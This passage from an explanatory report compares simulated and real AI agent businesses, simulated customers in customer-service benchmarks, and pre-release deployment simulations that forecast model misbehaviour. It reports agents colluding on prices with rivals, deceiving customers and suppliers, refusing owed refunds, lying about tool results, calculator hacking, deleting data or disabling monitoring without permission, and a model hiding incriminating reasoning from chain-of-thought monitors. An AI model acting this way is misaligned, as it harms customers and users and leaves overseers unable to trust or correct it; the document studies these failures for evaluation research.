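*AutoVend* (2026), which describes another simulated vending business, notes that an agent's final balance reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. Kinds of failure are easier to compare, so the table below lists them. A dash means that the published accounts describe no such case, and the last column gives a possible reason for the difference.

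| Failure | Simulation | Real business | Possible reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a false alarm | Reported the daily fee to the FBI | Emailed Anthropic's security team while confused about being human | |
| Pricing too low | GPT-4o mini outsold the human but earned less | Sold metal cubes below cost | |
| Doing nothing for long periods | o3-mini skipped day after day | Muse slept for over 40 hours | |
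| Forgetting rules | o3-mini stopped using the right format for commands | Luna forgot its lateness policy | |
| Deceiving outsiders | Invented price histories for suppliers | Billed strangers for work not done | |
| Losing track of deliveries | Tried to stock goods that had not arrived | – | People stocked the shelves and could correct the agent |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Opus 5, in all six Arena games | – | The office shop had no AI competitors |
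| Refusing refunds | Grok 4.7 refused most requests | – | Different models and customers |
| Yielding to persuasive customers | – | Gave discounts, free goods and a PlayStation | An equation cannot argue |
| Inventing payment details | – | Sent customers to a false Venmo account | The simulation collects card payments automatically |
| Buying unusable stock | – | Ordered eggs for a café without a stove | The simulation has no kitchen |
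| Mismanaging staff time | – | Did not tell staff about a large event | The simulation has no shifts |

Five of the twelve failures appear in both settings, but that count depends on how broadly we define each one. For example, we count reporting a fee to the FBI and emailing the security team as the same failure. The two reactions are similar, and both agents were Claude models from about the same time, but the first incident began with a late delivery and the second with an imaginary colleague. If a match required the same trigger as well as the same reaction, this row would not count. We drew up the categories after reading the records, so our choice of definitions could make the agreement look better or worse.

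Refunds are the most worrying difference for a company that wants to use the simulation. Simulated agents often kept money that they owed customers, while the agents in the Anthropic office gave too much away. A company that saw only the simulation might have added rules to protect customers, without realizing that it also needed rules to stop the agent from giving too much away. However, the office agents were Claude models from 2025 and the agents that refused refunds were mostly newer models, so this may be a difference between models. The simulated customers may also be a source of error.

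### Too few shops and a revised simulation

The simulated business and the real shop differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute a difference in results to the setting alone. Human help makes the comparison especially difficult because it hides failures. The agent in the simulation had instructions to expect no help, whereas Anthropic's staff had to take back control of the office business from the supposed new chief executive. Without them, the shop's record would probably have been worse.

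Andon Labs' leaderboard lists 63 models, which at five runs each makes more than 300 simulated businesses. There are only four comparable real ones: the office business, the newsroom machine, the San Francisco store and the Stockholm café. If a failure occurs in one shop in ten, the chance that none of the four has it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A dash in the real-business column is therefore weak evidence that a failure doesn't happen there. A dash in the simulation column is more informative because, with so many runs, it probably means either that the simulation cannot produce the failure or that nobody has looked for it.

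Later agreement between the simulation and the shops is also partly circular. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 because of what it had learned from its real machines. If agents in the new simulation struggle with late deliveries, as agents in real shops do, that is partly because Andon Labs added them. It even reused the name "Vendings and Stuff," which Claudius had given its office business, for the simulated company.

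Revising the simulation was still sensible, and it may well predict better now, but the shops that inspired the changes can't be used to test whether the changes worked. The San Francisco store and the café are a fairer test because they opened in 2026, after the revision. Their best-documented problems were a lack of customers, unsuitable stock and poor coordination with staff, none of which Andon Labs lists among its additions. On this small sample, the revised simulation did not predict much of what went wrong next, although a vending simulation could hardly be expected to cover problems specific to a café, such as those with eggs.

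### What a fair trial would hold fixed

A fair trial would use real vending machines, because that is the business the simulation represents. Researchers would run the same version of each model in both settings, with the same instructions, tools, memory, products and starting money, and score both by the same rule. Human helpers would carry out the agent's requests exactly, as the simulated helper does, and record every time they had to step in. Each intervention should count as a failure, even if the shop made money that month.

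Locations differ, so the models would have to take turns at each one. Suppose model A earns $900 in a busy lobby while model B earns $400 in a quiet one, a difference of $500. The next month they swap, and B earns $800 in the busy lobby while A earns $500 in the quiet one. Over both months, A averages $700 and B averages $600, so A is only $100 better, and the other $400 of the first month's gap was due to location. Swapping doesn't remove every unfair difference, since a model may inherit the previous model's stock and annoyed customers. Starting each month with fresh inventory would help with the stock, and repeating the trial in the reverse order would help with the customers.

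The trial would also need several models, because with only three, the model that ranks first in simulation has a one-in-three chance of coming first in the real trial by luck. With five, the chance of getting the whole order right by luck is 1 in 120. Simulated runs are affordable, at about $104 per simulated year for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. The real trial would be harder to complete, because a developer may replace a model before it has traded for a year. Researchers could instead compare one month of real trading with the first month of the simulation.

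Finally, Andon Labs would have to finish the simulation before the trial and not change it until all the results were in. It could then use some of the machines' records to improve the simulation and keep the rest to test the new version.

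## Replacing simulated users with people

A matched trial of simulated and real shops would be slow and expensive. In customer service, researchers have run a simpler version in which they replace only the simulated customer with a person and keep the same agent, tasks and simulated tools.

Most of these comparisons use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent handles requests to an online retailer or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the instruction describes the customer, Mei Davis, as "in debt and sad today, but very brief." She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money.

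The customer model opens with a request, then alternates messages with the agent. It receives the whole conversation but not the agent's database searches, and it outputs a stop signal when it classes the matter as settled. A program then checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contained the required facts, such as the size of a refund. Because the customer model generates its wording partly at random, the same customer and request can be simulated many times with different wording.

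### Why simulated customers behave differently

A simulated customer starts with a clear summary of the request, while a real customer may only partly remember the order. The simulated customer also has no typing to do, no money at stake and no time pressure. Most of the models used to simulate customers were built to be helpful assistants, which probably makes them polite and cooperative as customers too.

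*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that when GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a politeness marker such as "please," compared with 15% of people's messages. 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a name and a ZIP code and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished in three.

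Telling a simulated customer to withhold information until the agent asks for it does not reliably work. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) examined simulated customers with this instruction and found that revealing information too early was still their most common violation. One customer gave his name and phone number in his first message. Early disclosure barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. The success rate therefore did not show that the agent had skipped some of the work of gathering information.

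Simulated customers can also make a test harder, because their errors can cause an agent to fail through no fault of its own. *τ²-Bench* (2025) reports that manual checks found customer errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Errors serious enough to prevent completion of the task occurred in 12% and 13%, respectively.

### The same tasks with people in four countries

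In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people carry out 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for each of eight groups but found only 22 for a ninth. Six groups were in the United States, three of White speakers of Standard American English and three of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, divided by age. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The roughly 340 participants did four tasks each, which produced nearly 1,400 conversations.

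To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the retail test five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. For each level *i*, they compared the agent's success with people and with simulated customers, and combined the gaps into a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success in simulationᵢ|

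Here *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an overestimate at one level cannot offset an underestimate at another.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, compared with 50.0% in simulation, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where its success rate was 0% in simulation and 30.8% with people, and overestimated it on moderately hard tasks, where the rate was 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people.

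The table compares the five groups aged 18 to 34. The third column is the simulated average of 50.0% minus the success rate with people.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success with people | Error in the average | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | +0.8 | 13.0 |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | +9.0 | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
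| Nigeria | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The gap in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they selected people by race and dialect together, so dialect itself may not be the cause.

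The poor fit for Indian participants is less certain. A group of 40 people produces only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level. If the true success rate were 50%, the observed rate would differ from it by nearly 8 points on average through chance alone. The calibration error includes these chance differences as well as any faults in the simulation, so a gap between 13.0 and 18.9 for groups of this size is weak evidence of a real difference in fit.

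The result for the hardest tasks is also partly due to how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Some of the tasks labeled 0% were probably like this, and more simulated runs would have produced some successes too. The selection of tasks doesn't explain the overestimate at the 60% level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent averaged 67.8% across all the retail tasks, so repeating the tasks labeled 60% should, if anything, have raised their average slightly. But only three tasks were labeled 60%, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the overestimate.

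Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. A developer who read only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and could overlook how badly it copes with confused or forgetful customers.

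Replacing the simulated customer with a paid participant makes the test more realistic, but it is still a simulation because the participant is playing a role. If a participant forgot to mention the second item in the instructions, the program recorded a failure, whereas a real shopper is pursuing their own goal and has no instructions to forget.

### How errors cancel in an average

Suppose a company tests an agent on equal numbers of hard, medium and easy requests, with these results:

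| Requests | Success in simulation | Success with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 30% | −20 |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Easy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The predicted average is exactly right, although the calibration error is 13.3 points. But the prediction can be wrong when real customers bring a different mix of requests. If 10% are hard, 70% medium and 20% easy, the simulation predicts a success rate of 59%, but the agent achieves only 47%.

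For speakers of Standard American English, the errors nearly cancelled out. The simulated average was only 0.6 points below their actual success rate, but the simulated rates at each level of difficulty were off by an average of 11.7 points. Errors can also cancel across groups of customers, so a company that looks only at its overall success rate could miss that the agent serves speakers of one dialect much worse than others.

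### A second study with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which 451 people in the United States worked through all 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Each of three separate groups covered every task once. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers, each based on a different model.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% at best. This agrees with Seshadri and colleagues, who found that simulated customers are too polite and that the agent's average success with them tends to overstate its success with people. The two studies seem to differ on how much the customers write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the simulated customers as too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found similar message lengths, averaging 13.4 words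 in simulation and between 11.2 and 14.8 in the nine groups of people. Both can be true, because people who mix very short messages with long ones can have the same average as a model that always writes a full sentence.

The second study also compared the groups of people with one another and found a calibration error of 8.1 points, so even a perfect simulated customer would not score zero. GPT-4o came closest to that figure, at 9.6, while GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2. By this measure, the best simulated customer predicted one group of people almost as well as another group would have, though it was much worse at imitating how people write.

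These figures all depend on the program that decides whether the agent succeeded, and people often disagreed with its decisions. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order. Still, the 63.6% success rate does not measure how many customers were satisfied, so a simulation that matched it perfectly would not predict satisfaction.

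Making simulated customers more realistic has proved difficult. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness instead, which improved the fit for African American, Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened it for the others. They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, but this is not evidence that politeness matters, because a task with an even chance of success would change level about three times in four if someone repeated the five runs.

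Another option is to simulate users with a model trained on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants did substantially worse with such a model, and treats this as a sign that ordinary simulated users are too cooperative. But scores can also drop because the simulator plays the user badly. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with four specialized models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor grasp of their instructions, and one model sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

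### Swapping one simulated customer for another

A developer who cannot afford human participants can at least vary the model that simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues did this on all 115 retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nearly 9 points. If an agent scored 5 points higher than its predecessor in such a test, the entire gain might come from a change in the customer model.

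Jain and Sandhu found a wider range. They tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulated customers, and its average success across four kinds of business varied by 15.2 points depending on the customer. In retail, its success varied by 29.8 points. Much of this variation was due to one weak customer, GPT-5.4-mini, which also broke its instructions most often. Without it, the range in average success across the four businesses is 7.6 points.

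Some conclusions hold when the simulated user is replaced. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports that agents did better with a simulated person's help than alone, whichever of four models played the person. This claim covers the direction of the effect but not its size.

If simulated customers disagree, at least some of them must predict people's behavior poorly. Agreement is less informative because they may all share a bias, such as being too polite, and adding more of them would not remove it. Caban similarly points out that the judges who score conversations can agree perfectly even when the simulation is distorted.

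### What simulated users can still do

Simulated customers are cheap, with one of the better ones in Jain and Sandhu's study costing less than two cents per conversation. They can also make the same request many times, which few people would do, so they can be used to test an agent's consistency. In the original test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it would complete the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. A fault found this way, such as a refund to the wrong card, is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often real customers would trigger it.

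Simulated users might still rank agents correctly if they inflate every agent's success rate equally. Neither of the two large human studies can test this, because each paired people with only one agent.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.7 between people's ratings of AI assistants and those of simulated users with detailed profiles, in math tutoring and document writing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, then tested that method and five others on 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on websites, games and documents. These users had goals of their own and were not playing a role. The researchers compared rankings of nine agents with Kendall's τ:

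τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The SimulatorArena method put 30 pairs in the same order as real users and 6 in the opposite order, for a score of 0.67. A method based on Claude Sonnet 5 imitated users' behavior more closely but scored only 0.44, or 26 pairs to 10. So the most lifelike simulated user does not necessarily rank agents most accurately. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, also found that sounding human does not ensure a realistic success rate, but they reused the human conversations from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation.

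Agreement on 30 of 36 pairs is useful for discarding weak agents, but perhaps not for choosing between the top two. The agreement may also be somewhat inflated, because the same AI judge interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give an example of how a ranking can go wrong. A user asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files and another supplied only text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect."

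A model matched people most closely in a less demanding role. In *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant guides a person through chores in a simulated house, and a language model normally plays the person. Three people took over that role for 36 tasks. The success rates of four assistants changed by at most 6.5 points on average, and the best assistant stayed first, though second and third place changed. With the best assistant, the model and a person had the same outcome on 84% of tasks, compared with 85% for two people. But the role consisted of following instructions faithfully, which language models do well, whereas the customers of Anthropic's office shop were often impatient, vague or devious.

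### Checking simulated users against people

Developers sometimes validate a simulated user without involving any real ones. *VitaBench* (2025) scores its simulated user 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to its instructions and profile. A high score rules out some errors, but a simulated user can follow every instruction and still be far more patient than a real person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every type of request. Developers should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulated user and another to test it. To check a ranking of agents, they also need people to try several agents, which the large studies did not do. They should assign difficulty levels using separate runs, so that a streak of bad luck doesn't make a task look harder than it is.

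The number of people needed depends on how much the agents differ. To reliably tell an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, a developer needs about 80 human conversations with each. If the rates are 65% and 60%, it takes about 1,500 with each. A company can therefore afford to check whether an agent that did much better in simulation also does much better with people, but confirming a small difference may cost more than the difference is worth. The participants should also resemble the company's customers, since Seshadri and colleagues found that the same simulation matched some groups of people much better than others.

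## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer whose current model has millions of users can have an unreleased model answer their past messages, so it does not need to simulate users. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they used it to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave. In a forum post, they argued that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses."

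### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and pick user messages from them at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
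5. Fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply, and count how often each misbehavior occurs. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the current model to find three articles and then asked for a summary of each. The simulation keeps both requests and the current model's reply to the first, and the unreleased model writes the summaries. The grader checks whether the unreleased model described an article it never opened. If it did this in 20 of 100,000 sampled conversations, the forecast rate is 20 per 100,000.

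The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviors, of which eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

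Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers knew the outcome, since those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed when those models were already in use. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on a public research archive on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, which came from conversations between March 12 and 26.

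After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The earlier versions are on record, so readers can see how much each change affected the conclusions.

### How far off the forecasts were

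The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. An error of 10 per 100,000 would hardly matter for the most common behavior but would be huge for the rarest. Williams and colleagues therefore mostly used the multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

A forecast of 10 and a real rate of 20 give an error of 2, as does the reverse. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. The formula would divide by zero if a behavior never occurred in the sample, so the researchers added half a case to every count and one reply to every sample. Zero cases in 100,000 replies so becomes about 0.5 per 100,000.

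OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the models. The table shows six of the 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4, chosen to include good and bad forecasts. The naive baseline uses GPT-5.2's real rate as its forecast.

| Behavior (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of naive baseline |
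|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools (first row), which became about three times as common. It predicted the new rate almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was about one-sixth of GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behavior became about three times more common.

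Over the three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, in large part because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive baseline. The median error was about 1.5 for both, but the naive baseline's worst error was about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

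### Why the naive baseline is hard to beat

Before release, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their simulation would beat the naive baseline. The simulation's forecasts were closer than the baseline's for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but slightly worse on the average score they had chosen for the test. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well against the baseline by chance about 66% of the time, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

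The average score was not the multiplicative error but a measure of how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast. For a rare behavior with forecast *f* and real rate *r*, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately:

penalty = *f* − *r* + *r* × ln(*r* / *f*)

With rates expressed per 100,000, the simulation's penalty is about 105 for fabricated facts and 73 for calculator hacking. The score therefore penalized an error of 2.5 on a common behavior more than an error of 21 on a rarer one. This is reasonable if every incident does equal harm, but not if the rarer behavior is much more dangerous. Calculator hacking still accounts for most of the simulation's overall deficit, and without it the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

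The simulation looks better on behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer than the naive baseline in 8 of 11 cases. However, the naive baseline's multiplicative error equals the size of the change, so this comparison selects the cases where the baseline did badly. A developer can't identify these cases in advance, because it doesn't yet know which behaviors will change. As a rough guide, the simulation is worth using when a behavior is expected to change by more than the simulation's usual error.

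The two methods can also be combined. If the simulation is wrong by the same factor for both models, a developer can start from the old model's real rate and use the simulation only to predict the change:

new forecast = old real rate × (simulated new rate / simulated old rate)

For hateful content, this gives 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real 39.0 than either method alone. Across the nine kinds of forbidden content for which the paper lists the necessary rates, the geometric mean error is about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the naive baseline. This gain is small, covers only nine behaviors, and was calculated with the outcomes already known, so it needs to be tested on a future release.

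### Predicting the direction

OpenAI usually compares models before release by giving them difficult prompts taken from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. These prompts cover only the nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the real rates of these behaviors changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

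In a typical success, the simulation correctly predicted that harassment would rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but it badly underestimated the increase. The simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

The difficult prompts gave six wrong forecasts. Three of these involved extremism, where none of the models gave unsafe answers to the prompts, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which the researchers made without knowing the outcome. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

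For the 14 smaller changes, predictions from the simulation were right 8 times and predictions from the difficult prompts 9 times, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Small changes are hard to predict partly because the real rates vary over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of this variation comes from users.

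The fourth step, the search for new misbehavior, has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this search after release, and the behavior was fairly common, so they regard the result as limited evidence that the method would catch the next new misbehavior.

### Separating two sources of error

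A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Any remaining difference from the real rate then comes from the simulated environment, because the conversations are the ones users actually brought to the model. The test therefore measures environment fidelity, which is how closely the simulated tools, data and responses match those in production.

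The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

Here the rates on old and new conversations both come from the simulation. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the new conversations and 8 on the old ones. The simulated environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 2, and using old conversations lowers it by another factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5. If the simulation had given 16 on the old conversations, the two errors would have partly canceled, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.25.

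For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused the largest forecast errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. This would explain why the forecast for calculator hacking suffered most, since a model can misuse a browser only if the browser is available and works as it does in production. A change in what users ask probably makes opportunities for misuse somewhat more or less common, while a missing or altered tool can remove them almost entirely. The bottle tests at Lake 227 failed similarly, because they used the right water but shut out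 the air.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can check the simulated environment by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.5. Some of the differences could have been due to chance, but several were too large for that.

### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

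Tools matter even more for agents, because a coding agent may use them hundreds of times in one task, and each use can depend on files or services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would make the test more realistic, but the model could then cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recorded while employees used it. When the tested model issues a command, the second model writes a response, with four aids:

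- **The record of the original run.** If the new model issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same response, including temporary failures such as a lost connection.
- **The codebase as it was at the time.** The second model can run commands on a copy and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This provides examples of what a particular tool usually returns.
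- **Read-only access to online services.** The second model can look up information without changing anything.

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

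This doesn't prove that forecasts from the simulation are accurate. The judge may be poor at spotting differences, especially since GPT-5.4 also played the tools. Even a perfect judge could miss the differences that matter most for a forecast. Suppose that a misbehavior occurs in 35 of 100,000 real runs and never in the simulation, and that the two sets of runs are otherwise identical. The judge can recognize the real run when it contains the misbehavior, and must guess in all other cases:

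share of correct answers = 0.00035 + 0.99965 / 2 = 50.02%

The simulation would look almost perfectly real but predict that the misbehavior never happens. A simulation could also be easy to recognize and still predict behavior well. For example, a judge might identify every simulated run by an odd date format that doesn't affect how the agent behaves.

A comparison of misbehavior rates is therefore better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs with the imitated tools, its misbehavior rates matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error. But this is the easiest case, because a model replaying its own work is likely to issue similar commands, and the original record already contains the responses to them. A new model that approaches the task differently has to rely more on responses invented by the model that imitates the tools.

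### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for ChatGPT, one of which was that about 56 in 100,000 replies would contain unsafe harassment. This forecast left out the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. This makes the forecast hard to check, because a real rate of 30 in 100,000 could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the forecast was too high.

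OpenAI never properly checked those forecasts before the next system card. By then it had changed the simulation so much that the GPT-5.5 estimates and the real rates were no longer fully comparable, and it said a fair check was infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. A developer that keeps improving its simulation could avoid this problem by saving the old grader and running it on the new traffic too, which would show how well the old version did.

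The forecast for GPT-5.6 as a coding agent seems to have been more accurate. The simulation predicted that it would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' use, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, and GPT-5.6 couldn't find them and wiped three others instead. However, some of the conversations replayed in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 already in use at the company, which made this an easier test than a forecast from the old model's conversations alone.

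OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but OpenAI also found that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI had detected misbehavior in the GPT-5.6 simulation by reading that reasoning. If it used the same method for Astra, it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's.

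Checking the forecast after release will not expose this problem if the same grader also labels the real conversations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of 100,000 replies, in simulation and in real use, and the grader catches a quarter of the cases. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 10 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect. People would have to examine a sample of the replies that the grader passed to find the error.

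### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally run a deployment simulation, because only the developer has its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free use of ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations published. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

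Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. For deception and similar behaviors, the average error was 2.5 when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when it couldn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

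Individual estimates can have large errors even when the average error is small. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor who estimates 20 cases per 100,000 can therefore say only that the real rate is probably between about 2 and 220. That may be enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to check whether a developer has stayed within a limit of 30 per 100,000.

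The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. This is unsurprising, because WildChat contains few agent tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, so old conversations can reveal a fault that did not exist when people wrote them.

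Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four developers. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. But neither ranking comes from real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case their agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior.

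### What replaying conversations leaves out

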